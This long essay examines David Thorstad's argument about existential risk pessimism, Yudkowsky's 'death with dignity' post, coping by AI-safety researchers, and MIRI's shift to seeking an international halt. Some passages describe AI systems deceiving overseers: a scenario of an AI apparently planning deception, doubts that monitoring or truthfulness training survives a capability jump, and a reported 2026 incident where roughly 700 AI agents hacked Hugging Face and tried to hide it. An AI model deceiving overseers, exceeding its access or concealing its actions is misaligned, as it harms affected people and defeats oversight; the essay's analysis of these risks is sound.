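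The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that reducing a risk may be worth less when the risk is higher. He is responding to people who think both that existential risk this century is around 20% or more and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. For the sake of argument, he accepts their ethical assumptions, including that future people count as much as present ones and that expected value is added up in the usual way. He then argues that their pessimism about the risk undermines their case for the value of reducing it.

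### If the danger never ends

Thorstad starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Nothing has any value after extinction. Humanity has a 1 − r chance of getting through this century, a (1 − r)² chance of getting through the next one too, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

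v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r.

If the risk is 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999v. At 20% it is worth 4v, and at 99% it is worth about 0.01v, which is roughly the value of one year of human life as it is now.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks alone. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for everything after it, which adds up to v ÷ r. The value of the cut is therefore

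fr × (v ÷ r) = fv.

The r cancels out. A 10% cut is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is tiny or close to certain:

| | 20% risk | 99% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points removed by a 10% cut | 2 | 9.9 |
| Value of surviving this century | 5v | 1.01v |
| Value of the cut | 0.1v | 0.1v |

The cut is almost five times as likely to save humanity from this century's disaster at 99% risk as at 20%, but what it saves is worth only about a fifth as much. Reducing risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth 0.05v at 20% risk and 0.01v at 99%.

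Even eliminating this century's risk completely would add only v, the value of one century of human life. That is an enormous amount of good but not an astronomical one, and the difference matters when someone's own contribution is small. In Thorstad's example, an action that lowers the risk by one part in a trillion would be worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

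The result depends on caring about later centuries. Someone who cares only about this century would value the same cut at frv, which rises with the risk. If 8 billion lives are at stake, cutting the risk by a tenth saves an average of 160 million lives when the risk is 20% and 792 million when it is 99%. So Thorstad's argument doesn't apply to a pessimist who works on AI safety to protect her children and everyone else alive today. He acknowledges that benefits to present people might justify some of this work.

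One objection is that future centuries could be far better than this one, with more people living longer and happier lives, and Thorstad considers this case too. At 20% risk, a 10% cut is worth 0.5v if the value of a century grows in proportion to how far away it is, and 4.5v if it grows with the square of that distance. With cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation spreading through space in every direction, the cut is worth 60.5v. But at 99% risk, the cut is worth between 0.10v and 0.11v in all three cases, because almost nobody lives to see the growth.

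Reducing the risk in every future century at once doesn't help much either. A permanent 10% cut is worth about 0.56v when the risk is 20%, and about 0.11v when it is 99%. A permanent 90% cut is worth 45v at 20% risk and about 9v at 99%.

### If surviving once is enough

Thorstad thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations on many worlds discovering science, gaining the power to destroy themselves, and either perishing or learning to limit that power. He called this stage the time of perils. On this view, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this stage.

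Suppose that the risk is high only this century and falls to 1% in every century after it. Surviving this century is then worth 100v, which is v for the century itself plus 99v for the later ones. That figure no longer depends on how high the risk is now, so each percentage point of risk removed this century is worth v. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 2v if the risk is 20% and 9.9v if it is 99%. The same proportional cut is now almost five times as valuable at the higher risk, as most people would have expected.

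The perilous period has to be short, however. If it lasts N centuries, and V is the value of the safe future after it, then a cut in this century's risk is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1)V.

The first part is never more than v. The second can be huge, but it shrinks with every extra century of danger, because people have to survive those centuries to reach the safe future. Thorstad calculates that with 20% risk for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that, a 10% cut now is worth 160v. If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.1v, about the same as if no safe future followed.

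He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. For one, the danger lasts a weekend, and if she survives she will probably have a long and happy life. She should spend a lot on staying alive until Monday. The other faces the same danger every day for a year and will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he would be wiser to enjoy the time he has.

The length of the danger matters even more to people who think doom is nearly certain. If the risk is 20% per century during the perilous period and 1% per century afterward, making the period last two centuries instead of one lowers the value of a 10% cut from 2v to 1.6v. If the risk during the period is 99%, the value falls from 9.9v to 0.2v. For someone that pessimistic, the cut has a high value only if the danger ends almost as soon as humanity has survived it once.

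### What does effort do to the risk?

Even with a short time of perils, the value of an action depends on how many percentage points it removes, and people can reasonably disagree about how that number changes with the risk. The figures below use a single perilous century followed by a 1% risk per century:

| Risk this century | Value of a 10% proportional cut | Value of doubling the odds of survival |
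|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1v | 0.5v |
| 20% | 2v | 8.9v |
| 50% | 5v | 16.7v |
| 90% | 9v | 8.2v |
| 99% | 9.9v | 1.0v |
| 99.9% | 10v | 0.1v |

Someone who raises her estimate of the risk from 20% to 99% should value reducing it by a tenth of its level about five times as much as before. If her work doubles the odds of survival, she should value it about a ninth as much as she did at 20%. She can't tell from the time of perils hypothesis which of these effects her work has.

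A 10% cut in risk improves the odds of survival much more when the risk is high. Cutting a 20% risk to 18% improves the odds by about 14%, while cutting a 99% risk to about 89% makes them about 12 times better. Anyone who claims that the same year of research would achieve a 10% cut in either case is therefore assuming that research improves the odds far more when the risk is higher.

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán extends Thorstad's model in many directions but keeps proportional cuts to risk, because they build in diminishing returns, which he considers realistic. Starting from a 99% risk, three successive 10% cuts remove 9.9, 8.9 and 8.0 percentage points. On the logistic success curve, by contrast, the first doubling of the odds of success from there adds only 1 point to the chance of success, and the seventh adds 17.

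Diminishing returns are realistic if people can start with the easiest improvements. But people who put doom at 99% usually think easy improvements wouldn't be enough to save anyone, so a model in which the first unit of effort has the largest effect assumes something they deny.

Some kinds of work reduce risk by a fixed proportion. Suppose a new safeguard has a 10% chance of preventing the disaster, however hard alignment turns out to be and whatever else has gone wrong. It would prevent a tenth of the cases that would otherwise have ended in doom, cutting the risk by 10%. A campaign for a halt agreement could work like this. The effect of alignment research that must meet a high standard to succeed is more like doubling the odds of survival.

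A safeguard against only one of several dangers achieves less than one against all of them. Suppose there are two independent dangers this century, each with a 90% chance of killing everyone, so the total risk is 99%. Cutting one of them by 10%, from 90% to 81%, raises the chance of survival from 1% to 1.9%, which is close to the effect of doubling the odds of survival. The more likely it is that other dangers would kill everyone anyway, the less a proportional cut in any single danger is worth.

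The value of reducing a risk also depends on how long the reduction lasts. Muñoz Morán divides time into years instead of centuries, partly because century-long steps are useless for analyzing AI that may arrive soon. He gives the example of a law restricting computing power for AI that a new government repeals after five years. Suppose the perilous period is a decade with a 20% risk each year, which leaves an 11% chance of survival. Halving the risk for the first five years would raise that chance to 19%, and halving it for all ten would raise it to 35%.

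### Would an aligned superintelligence end the danger?

Thorstad doubts that the time of perils is real. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), an earlier version of his argument, he called the hypothesis "probably false". In the published paper, he says more cautiously that nobody has supported it well. His general reason for doubt is that pessimists blame new technology for the danger, and technology will keep advancing, so it is unclear why the risk would fall.

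One possible reason for risk to fall is that humanity will become wiser. Ord hopes that it will develop virtues such as patience and unity, as a child does when growing up. Thorstad replies that pessimists need risk to fall by much more than even perfect unity could explain. The leaders of a world government would have only 20 times as many people to protect as the leaders of a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than seven times as many as the leaders of India or China.

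Another answer comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which rich people gain little from consuming more and have a lot to lose, so they spend more on safety, and risk eventually falls toward zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. But in the model, consumption creates the risk, whereas pessimists mostly fear technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. The model also assumes that society spends its resources in the best possible way, but real countries have an incentive to leave the cost of global safety to others.

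Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the combined existential risk from all natural causes at 1 in 10,000 over the next century and the total existential risk at 1 in 6. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence could take over the Earth and then be unable to deal with a few colonists on Mars.

He leaves one argument unanswered, and it matters most for near-certain doom views. In a footnote, he mentions the possibility that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks, but he says the questions this raises are too difficult to address in a paper. If his other objections succeed, AI is the main remaining way to defend the time of perils hypothesis.

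Many people who expect doom already accept most of this argument. A superintelligence powerful enough to destroy humanity could presumably also stop a terrorist from releasing a virus or a careless company from building a second, misaligned superintelligence, if it wanted to. *Time of perils*, on the EA Forum, quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's reasons for expecting risk to fall close to zero within a few centuries. One is that aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI. Another is that AI police could enforce the same treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

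In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad challenges an assumption behind this picture. He argues that AI probably won't become vastly more intelligent than its designers through accelerating self-improvement. Good ideas get harder to find, and he cites estimates that the research effort needed to double the power of computer hardware grew 18-fold. If superintelligence emerges slowly, rival projects will have time to catch up, and no single system is likely to end up in charge of the world.

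Chen and colleagues' work with automated researchers shows that AI can already speed up some AI research, but it doesn't answer the central question of how long such gains can continue. But Thorstad's doubts are hard to use against people who think doom is nearly certain, because those doubts also weaken the case for doom. If no AI becomes powerful enough to make the world permanently safe, it is less clear that one will become powerful enough to destroy it.

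An AI that could defeat humanity might still fail to protect it, because a protector has to succeed for as long as there are dangers, not just once. The AI might have to keep its values through thousands of years of changes to its own design, and nobody has tested anything like that. It might also obey people who later misuse it.

In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Matthew Rendall replies to Thorstad that pessimists don't need to be confident about any of this. He begins with the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction every year. Over 10,000 years, that leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of survival, which Rendall finds far too low. He thinks the mistake is to treat every danger like nuclear war, which threatens people for as long as the weapons exist. Superintelligence may instead be a danger that humanity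 has to get through only once, or no danger at all if it turns out to be impossible.

Rendall thinks it reasonable to give a 5% or 10% chance that something, perhaps a benign superintelligence, will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why he hadn't said 0.5% or 50%, he said it was just his subjective judgement, but he was fairly confident that 0.5% was too low.

In Thorstad's model, even a small chance of reaching safety can make reducing risk now much more valuable. If safety means a 0.01% risk per century, reaching it is worth 10,000v. A 5% chance that surviving this century leads there is worth 500v, which is more than being sure of a future with a 1% risk per century. If the risk now is 99%, a 10% cut in it would then be worth about 50v. If the chance of reaching safety is instead 0.5%, as Rendall's critic suggested, the cut would still be worth about 5v, or 50 times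 its value in the simple model.

These calculations work only if surviving because of the effort gives humanity the same chance of reaching safety as surviving in any other way. Suppose Farah thinks there is a 95% chance that the risk in every century is 99% and a 5% chance that it is 1%. If humanity survives this century, she should raise her probability that the world is the safer one from 5% to 84%. So, on average, humanity has a future worth having if it survives.

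A 10% cut in the risk is worth 0.1v, not the 8v or so that Farah might get by multiplying the average number of points it removes by the average value of surviving. In the dangerous world, the cut removes many points but leads to a future that is almost worthless. In the safe world, the future is long but there is hardly any risk to remove. Multiplying the averages combines the large reduction from one world with the long future from the other. To value the cut more highly, Farah needs a reason to think that the danger itself will fall after this century, not just that it may have been low all along.

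A halt agreement raises a similar problem if it keeps humanity alive through this century without solving alignment, because the danger is still there when the agreement ends. Suppose the next century carries the same 99% risk and each century after that carries 1%. Surviving this century is then worth only 2v, compared with 100v if an aligned superintelligence had ended the danger. If people use the halt to reduce the next century's risk to 50%, surviving this one is worth 51v. Most of the long-term value of a halt therefore comes from what people do during it, or from making it last.

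### After a narrow escape

Even if we survive and the future lasts that long, it might not be worth 99v. The sums so far treat every century after the danger as no worse than this one. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists other problems that advanced AI would raise, such as what rights digital beings should have, who should own the resources of space, and whether AI will help people reason together or distort their beliefs. It warns that many of these won't be handled well by default and that institutions may have very little time to deal with them.

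If the centuries after this one are on average only a tenth as good, surviving is worth v + 9.9v, or 10.9v, and each percentage point is worth about a ninth of what it was. If they are worse than having no future at all, surviving could do more harm than good. They would only have to be slightly worse, because a long future whose centuries were each worth less than −v/99 would outweigh the value of the present one.

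How good the future is may also depend on how humanity got there. If a civilisation survived a 99% chance of doom by luck, that would be a reason to expect a worse future, because it would still have the companies, governments and rivalries that had nearly killed it, and perhaps a superintelligence controlled by whoever happened to win the race. There would be reason to expect a better future if it survived because rival governments agreed to stop and kept their word, since they would have shown more wisdom than Thorstad expects.

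Suppose, for illustration, that humanity would achieve 20% of the later value if it escaped a 99% risk and 80% if it escaped a 20% risk. Cutting the risk by 10% would then be worth about 2.1v at the higher risk and 1.6v at the lower one, so most of the fivefold advantage of working on the higher risk would disappear. Doubling the odds of survival would be worth 0.2v at the higher risk and 7.1v at the lower one, about 35 times as much. A pessimist who expects a bad future even after survival may therefore do more good by improving that future, unless the improvement also depends on the 1% chance that anyone is there to benefit from it.

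## How do people who expect failure justify continuing?

Some people expect humanity to fail at AI safety and work on it anyway. They justify this partly by arguing that the work might still succeed, but they also give reasons that don't depend on success.

Soares seems to have taken up the work despite poor odds. In 2014, the year he left Google to join MIRI, the Financial Times reported that he saw only a 5% chance of anyone building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, says the estimate later rose above 10% for a while and then fell again.

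Yudkowsky explained his own reasons most fully in the "death with dignity" post, which he published on April Fool's Day in 2022.

### The post and the joke

The title announced that MIRI had adopted a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". Yudkowsky began by describing how he expected the end to come. In his account, a researcher at a leading laboratory finds signs that an AI might be planning to deceive people. The managers ask what they should do, and nobody knows. They can't be certain that the AI means harm, and rival projects are close behind, so they carry on, and the signs soon disappear.

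Yudkowsky thought humanity would have a little more dignity in that case than if nobody had looked for the warning sign. He measured dignity in log odds of survival, rather than by how well people behave in defeat. When an imaginary questioner asked whether dying with dignity meant accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, he answered, "Don't be ridiculous. How would that increase the log odds of Earth's survival?"

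Toward the end, Yudkowsky writes that people who might panic should have an easy way out. A questioner then asks hopefully whether the whole thing is an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky replies, and adds that it is a preview of what he might need to say later if things get that desperate.

Many readers didn't know what to make of this. In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares approved, Bensinger explained that only the title and the answer about the joke were jokes. The rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, and he had already used the phrase about dignity in an online discussion the previous November. Bensinger also denied that MIRI had given up or that it required its researchers to think this way. In a survey he had run a year earlier, the five MIRI researchers who replied put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, so only two of them thought doom was nearly certain.

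### What if the chance were exactly zero?

Yudkowsky gave several reasons for continuing without clearly separating them. One way to distinguish them is to ask which would still apply if humanity had no chance of survival. He probably didn't believe the chance was exactly zero, although he wrote "0%" more than once. One commenter took the figure to mean a chance so low that people could make a lot of progress and still not reach 10%.

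The most obvious reason to work on a problem is that the work might help solve it. That reason disappears if the chance of success is exactly zero, because doubling the chance would leave it at zero. No amount of work would then add any dignity by Yudkowsky's definition.

Yudkowsky also thought he might be wrong about something fundamental, and that alignment might therefore be easier than he expected. People could benefit from this only if they were prepared. In the 2021 discussion, his example of preparation was a trustworthy team that could run large machine-learning experiments without publishing them. No such team seemed to exist, and he thought people would plausibly need one in any scenario where there was hope.

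Suppose there is a 2% chance of a lucky surprise, and humanity currently has a 10% chance of making good use of one. The chance of survival is then 0.2%. If preparation raises the 10% to 40%, the chance of survival rises to 0.8%, even though the surprise is no more likely. This reason for continuing also fails if the chance of survival is exactly zero, because that already rules out any surprise that could save anyone.

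Yudkowsky's case for honesty is partly strategic. If people who understood the danger lied to keep everyone calm, others would have little reason to believe them when a real opportunity came and they needed help. A commenter with experience in public relations doubted the strategy, arguing that most people outside Yudkowsky's community don't value such bluntness and that it could make working with them harder. But he also wrote that if everyone was going to die anyway, he might as well speak plainly, a reason that doesn't depend on any hope of success.

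He made a similar argument about moral rules in general: "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." There is no point in lying, stealing or hurting people to save the world if it will end regardless. This argument is strongest when the chance of success is zero and weakens as the odds improve, which is odd for a moral rule. At even odds, someone could claim that the chance of saving the world justified breaking the rules.

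Yudkowsky answers that extreme unethical acts wouldn't save the world, whatever the people proposing them think. He compares them to robbing a bank to feed the poor, which sounds beneficial only to people who forget what happens to a society where everyone does it. He is probably right about most such schemes, but someone who thinks it is wrong to hurt innocent people doesn't need to settle whether they would work, and has the same reason to refrain whatever the odds.

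Finally, Yudkowsky was glad that MIRI had tried. He thought it would have been much sadder to face the end wondering whether a serious effort would have been enough. MIRI could still be proud of its work if alignment turned out to have been impossible all along, but that pride gives nobody a reason to work on something they know to be impossible. Similarly, a doctor can be proud of trying to revive a patient who turns out to have been dead already, but it would be strange for her to carry on once she knew.

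One commenter went further and quoted Isaac Asimov's remark that "the good fight has its own values", even if it is sure to end in defeat. Someone who feels this way can continue even when they know the chance of success is exactly zero. They are hard to argue with, but they will also struggle to persuade anyone else, and the feeling gives them no basis for choosing which fight to take on.

Another commenter took Yudkowsky's pessimism literally and suggested that civilisation needs hospice care, which patients normally enter when they expect to die within six months. The commenter thought that delaying a hostile AI by a year would still be worth a lot, but that people should concentrate on using the remaining time well once even delay became impossible. Anyone who works on AI safety only for its results should agree.

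### "We're dead anyway unless my plan works"

When survival is very unlikely, people are especially tempted to assume that a plan for saving the world will work, even if there are good reasons to think it will fail. They argue that everyone will die if the plan fails, so they might as well count on it.

She is right that if everyone would die whatever she did, that possibility gives her no reason to choose one action over another. Garfinkel's advice to assume that we are in a tightrope world relies on the same point. But she wrongly assumes that either her scheme works or nothing does, when something else might have worked if her scheme hadn't got in the way.

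Suppose Gita's scheme has a 1% chance of saving humanity. All other efforts have a combined chance of 3%, but her scheme would use up enough money and goodwill to cut that to 1.5%. If she goes ahead, humanity's chance of survival falls from 3% to about 2.5%. She wouldn't notice the loss if she thought only about the world where her scheme succeeds.

Yudkowsky thinks desperate schemes usually do harm. Their inventors tend to dismiss every objection by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise, and the schemes take resources from more realistic work. One commenter parodied such plans by suggesting that starting a third world war might give humanity a 2% chance of aligning AI.

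He also expects people to overestimate how likely their schemes are to work. Alignment is full of nasty surprises, so he would give about a 50% chance to a plan that seemed to him certain to succeed, and no chance to one that seemed 40% likely. Going from 40% to zero is too harsh as a general rule, since hidden obstacles can make a mediocre plan much worse without making it impossible. But few people who are desperate for a plan to work will be too pessimistic about it.

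As Coral warned Amber, people also rarely stop at one convenient assumption. If Gita makes five, and each independently has a 20% chance of being true, the world she is planning for has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being the real one. Yudkowsky says people who think like this usually don't keep count.

Three months after Yudkowsky's post, Soares accused several alignment researchers of something similar in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He expects AI to go through a "sharp left turn", when its abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment doesn't. One proposal was to train AIs to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares objected that nobody knew how to keep an AI truthful through the turn, so the proposal assumed a solution to the problem it was supposed to solve. Another proposal was to train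 a second system to report what the first one knew. He thought this was "assuming its way clean out of reality", because the second system might stop understanding the first just when its reports mattered most.

Soares warned that he might have misrepresented these researchers, and he praised all of them for trying. He also accepted that some of them might not believe in the sharp left turn, which is a bigger concession than he seemed to realise. If a researcher plans for gradual change because she thinks such a turn is unlikely, she disagrees with Soares about the facts but isn't escaping from reality. His accusation is fair only against researchers who share his view of the danger but plan as if they didn't.

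### Is there still room for hope?

Yudkowsky's advice to prepare for a lucky surprise makes sense only because he might be wrong, and relying on that chance can look like the wishful thinking he warns against. The same is true of Emil, who works mainly in case a hopeful view he considers unlikely turns out to be right.

Emil hasn't changed his beliefs, however. He still thinks a laboratory probably wouldn't heed a warning.

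Emil's hope is also less specific than Gita's. Suppose the 2% chance of a lucky surprise consists of ten possible surprises, each with a 0.2% chance. General preparation that raises humanity's chance of using whichever one occurs from 10% to 40% adds 0.6 percentage points to the chance of survival. A scheme that guarantees success if one particular surprise occurs, and is useless otherwise, adds only 0.18 points. Yudkowsky thinks that if humanity survives, it will probably be because people were ready for good luck that nobody had predicted.

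Yudkowsky warns that most surprises will be bad. If engineers misunderstand rockets, the rocket usually blows up sooner than they feared rather than flying perfectly on half the fuel. But when survival is already very unlikely, bad surprises can't lower the chance much further. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%, and that nine out of ten surprises would divide it by ten while the tenth would multiply it by ten. The average chance after a surprise would be about 0.11%, with more than 90% of that coming from the lucky case. So he can expect mostly bad surprises and still have good reason to prepare for the rare good one.

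He may go too far when he tells people to try to improve the "real world", where their efforts won't be enough to save them. That world is only the outcome he considers most likely. For Emil, facing reality should include facing the 10% chance that things are better than they look.

### Other ways to stay motivated

One commenter said the post's attitude amounted to giving up. Another said it had brought them to tears, and a third decided to try to solve alignment after realising that the experts had no idea what to do. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a list of resources for people distressed about AI, notes that many others later published their own coping strategies.

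Bensinger didn't recommend Yudkowsky's attitude to everyone. He thought people could lose touch with reality by refusing to think about defeat, or lose their motivation by dwelling on it. He advised people to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked for them.

Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but found its name depressing. When he searched for "dying with dignity" online, the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their lives. He preferred "play to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will almost certainly lose if she only tries to limit the damage, so she should work out which cards could still win her the game (her "outs") and plan for one of them to turn up.

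Playing to your outs is very close to assuming that an unlikely plan will work. In a card game this is good advice, because the player knows which cards are in her deck and a heavy defeat is no worse for her than a narrow one. With AI, nobody knows what all the outs are, and a reckless gamble might bring disaster sooner or ruin somebody else's plan. Ladish recognised this risk and wrote that people without outs should look for some instead of settling for the closest thing they can find, and that being behind doesn't excuse a bad or violent plan.

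Ladish thought it was reasonable to work on one essential part of a plan even if the other parts would probably fail. If a plan needs three independent things to go right, each with a 10% chance, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. Someone who raises one of those chances to 20% doubles the plan's chance of success, and doesn't have to believe the other two things will go right.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* presents Yudkowsky's attitude as one of three ways to avoid despair. A person who cares about human survival but sees no decent chance of achieving it might stay in bed, or spend a technology salary on short-term pleasures, instead of doing whatever has the best chance of success. The first way to avoid this, and the ideal one, is to change her psychology so that long odds don't discourage her, but few people manage it. The second is to persuade herself that there is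 more hope. The third, which Yudkowsky suggests, is to change her goal from saving humanity to improving its odds.

Someone who expects failure can change her goal instead of her beliefs, and the case for doing so is that it distorts her decisions less. People infer beliefs from other beliefs, so if she talks herself into thinking that survival is likely, she will probably start making bad predictions about AI as well. If she changes only her goal, her beliefs can stay accurate. Soldiers in a hopeless battle do something similar when they resolve to fight until they die without expecting a miracle.

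A new goal can still mislead someone who expects failure. Measuring progress in log odds can favour the wrong plan when the results are uncertain, and a person who aims at dignity may end up trying to look dignified. Yudkowsky defines dignity by how much an action improves humanity's odds of survival, but the word's ordinary meaning makes that easy to forget. An eloquent warning that nobody in power reads may seem dignified even if it does nothing to improve those odds.

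One commenter suspected that the idea was a way to justify alignment research when the chance of success was close to zero. Another, who liked the post, imagined a man who decides early in life to build a time machine. He gradually realises that it won't work but can't bring himself to stop, because success would be so valuable, even though he would do better to invent a flying car.

Expected value can sometimes justify work at very low odds without any appeal to dignity. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance of survival would save, on average, 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive today. But a person responsible for one ten-thousandth of that improvement would save less than one life on average, and could probably save more by donating to a good health charity. If she stayed in AI safety for the sake of dignity, the first commenter would be right about her.

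Daniel Speyer questions calculations of this kind in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for the winter gathering Secular Solstice. Critics used to accuse AI safety advocates of exploiting a tiny chance of catastrophe, as in Pascal's mugging. Speyer considers that unfair, but points out that if catastrophe is nearly certain, the tiny chance is now the chance of survival. Anyone who appeals to how wonderful the future could be is then making the same kind of argument as the mugger. He also doesn't think people should force themselves to be optimistic, since that would betray their commitment to truth and might take away their last chance to enjoy life.

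But Speyer doubts that the odds are so low once people allow for everything they don't know. He suggests that for some people the difficulty is emotional. A small chance may feel like no chance even when it is large enough to be worth acting on, much as a computer can round a tiny number down to zero. He offers dignity as "an option" for such people and says he isn't sure how far he accepts it himself.

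### How Yudkowsky and Soares live

Yudkowsky says he worked hardest when he thought humanity had about a 50% chance of survival, because effort raises the odds most at that point, and that he partly burned himself out. By 2022 he was "trying a little less hard". On a logistic success curve, effort barely changes the odds when they are near zero, so someone who cared only about raising the chance of survival, and had anything else worthwhile to do, would surely have cut back much more.

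A year later he was campaigning in public. He told an interviewer that when he wrote an article calling for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, he expected the idea to have no popular support. He wrote it anyway because he thought it would "lack dignity to not even try to say what ought to be done".

Journalists often ask Yudkowsky how he copes. He gave three answers in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), although he doubted they would help anyone else. As a fiction writer, he thinks the character who goes mad because the world is ending is a cliché, and he refuses to play it. He also reminds himself that the end of the world isn't about him. Finally, he decides to stay sane, and he avoids telling himself that a breakdown would be natural because he thinks people often do foolish things after telling themselves that they will.

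He applies the second rule to his own past. As a teenager, he tried to speed up the creation of self-improving AI, which he now regards as a mistake. He reviewed what he had done wrong and changed his approach, but he saw no reason to make a show of remorse when he could be working on the danger.

These methods might prevent a breakdown, but they don't give anyone a reason to continue. One commenter pointed out that people who had hoped to leave a mark on the world will need a new idea of what to do if the world isn't going to last. Someone replied, "Stay still, die quietly," arguing that even this is better than going crazy and that anyone who thinks of a better plan can switch to it. Another commenter asked Yudkowsky whether he was still working toward a good outcome or had given up, and thought that sharing his overall plan would help other people stay sane.

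Soares told Bateman that he realised how serious the problem was on Thanksgiving Day in 2012 and grieved then, but that he doesn't lose much sleep over it now. He cares about everything humanity might still become, and also about particular people. He has met plenty of people who say that maybe humanity should die, but none who say it about their own little sister, and humanity is made up of other people's little sisters.

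In Raskin's *Interview with Nate Soares*, Soares says that he expects to die from AI but that there is "plenty of hope that we live", because world leaders could decide to stop. When Raskin asked why he tries to think more clearly, Soares answered that his civilisation seems to be trying to kill itself and that clear thinking would help him prevent it. He said it would also help with his relationships and with the hobbies he has kept up despite the emergency, such as trying to give proof-checking software stronger mathematical foundations.

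He has given up saving for retirement. Gioino reports that by October 2026 he hadn't paid into his pension account for about ten years. In the same interview, he said he does everything he can to stop the disaster. These choices are consistent because savings are useful only if he lives to spend them, and his work might make that more likely, while saving doesn't.

Soares told Bateman in 2025 that he no longer had hope in alignment research, because humanity won't get a second try. His hopes now depend more on how people respond to the danger. In September 2026, *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) urged the public to act immediately. That July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in many cases tried to hide it. In October he told an interviewer that the incident gave him hope, because it showed people part of what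 he had been warning about without, as far as anyone knew, doing lasting harm.

Jacob Coxon contacted Soares a day or two before leaving Anthropic, and Soares suggested that he consider organising his colleagues instead of quitting. Coxon quit anyway, and by another piece of luck, his post brought the subject to millions of people. "I'm super glad that he ignored my advice," Soares said. This illustrates why preparing for one particular surprise is risky, since even Soares, who has spent more than a decade on the problem, couldn't tell which action would get the public's attention.

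Soares has also described how he would like to face the end, referring to a 1948 essay by C.S. Lewis about living with the atomic bomb, in which the bomb falls on people playing tennis instead of cowering under desks. Soares preferred an activity that might stop the bomb: "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties."

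## What do they think can still change the outcome?

MIRI spent most of its history looking for ways to align a superintelligence, but now mostly tries to stop anyone from building one. Its leaders want an enforced international agreement to halt progress toward superintelligence. When they began seeking the agreement, they thought they would probably fail.

### Why MIRI turned to governments

Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. Its last big research push began in 2017, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed". In late 2021 Yudkowsky said he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

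In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI had previously put more hope in alignment than in an international ban, because a ban was so obviously difficult. Two things changed its mind in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 was more capable than some MIRI staff had expected, which suggested that researchers had less time. The public and politicians also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in TIME calling for a worldwide halt was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

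MIRI still thought that policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. If building superintelligence with current methods is nearly always fatal, most of the remaining hope is that nobody builds it that way.

The logarithmic arithmetic from earlier shows how much this reasoning depends on the conditional claim. Suppose Hana thinks there is a 95% chance that somebody builds superintelligence with present methods, and a 99% chance that it kills everyone if they do. Assume AI is otherwise harmless. Doubling the odds that nobody builds it would raise humanity's chance of survival by 4.5 percentage points, while doubling the odds that it turns out well if built would raise that chance by only 0.9 points.

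Ivan agrees with Hana about governments but thinks superintelligence would have only a 50% chance of being fatal. For him, doubling the odds of prevention adds 2.3 points, while doubling the odds of successful alignment adds 15.8. So Hana should probably campaign and Ivan should probably stay in the laboratory, though both would welcome a ban. One participant in the discussion of MIRI's announcement similarly said they would be much less keen on government intervention if they thought researchers might solve alignment in time.

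Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the change in a footnote to the announcement. She wrote that MIRI was better at research than at campaigning, and that she expected more from persuading the people who run AI laboratories than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Nearly three years later, no government has agreed to a halt.

A commenter thought MIRI was giving up on research too early, since perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment. A field can look hopeless until somebody drops a mistaken assumption that everyone in it shares. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. But nobody can predict when such a breakthrough will come, and MIRI thought there was little time left.

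By May 2024, MIRI's stated aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) worldwide. It feared that ordinary political bargaining would reduce any bill to an ineffective compromise, so it decided to speak bluntly and accept that some people would stop inviting it to meetings. It also made a smaller request, that governments and laboratories create an "off switch" by preparing the laws, monitoring and procedures needed for a shutdown, even if they weren't yet willing to order one.

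### What the agreement would stop

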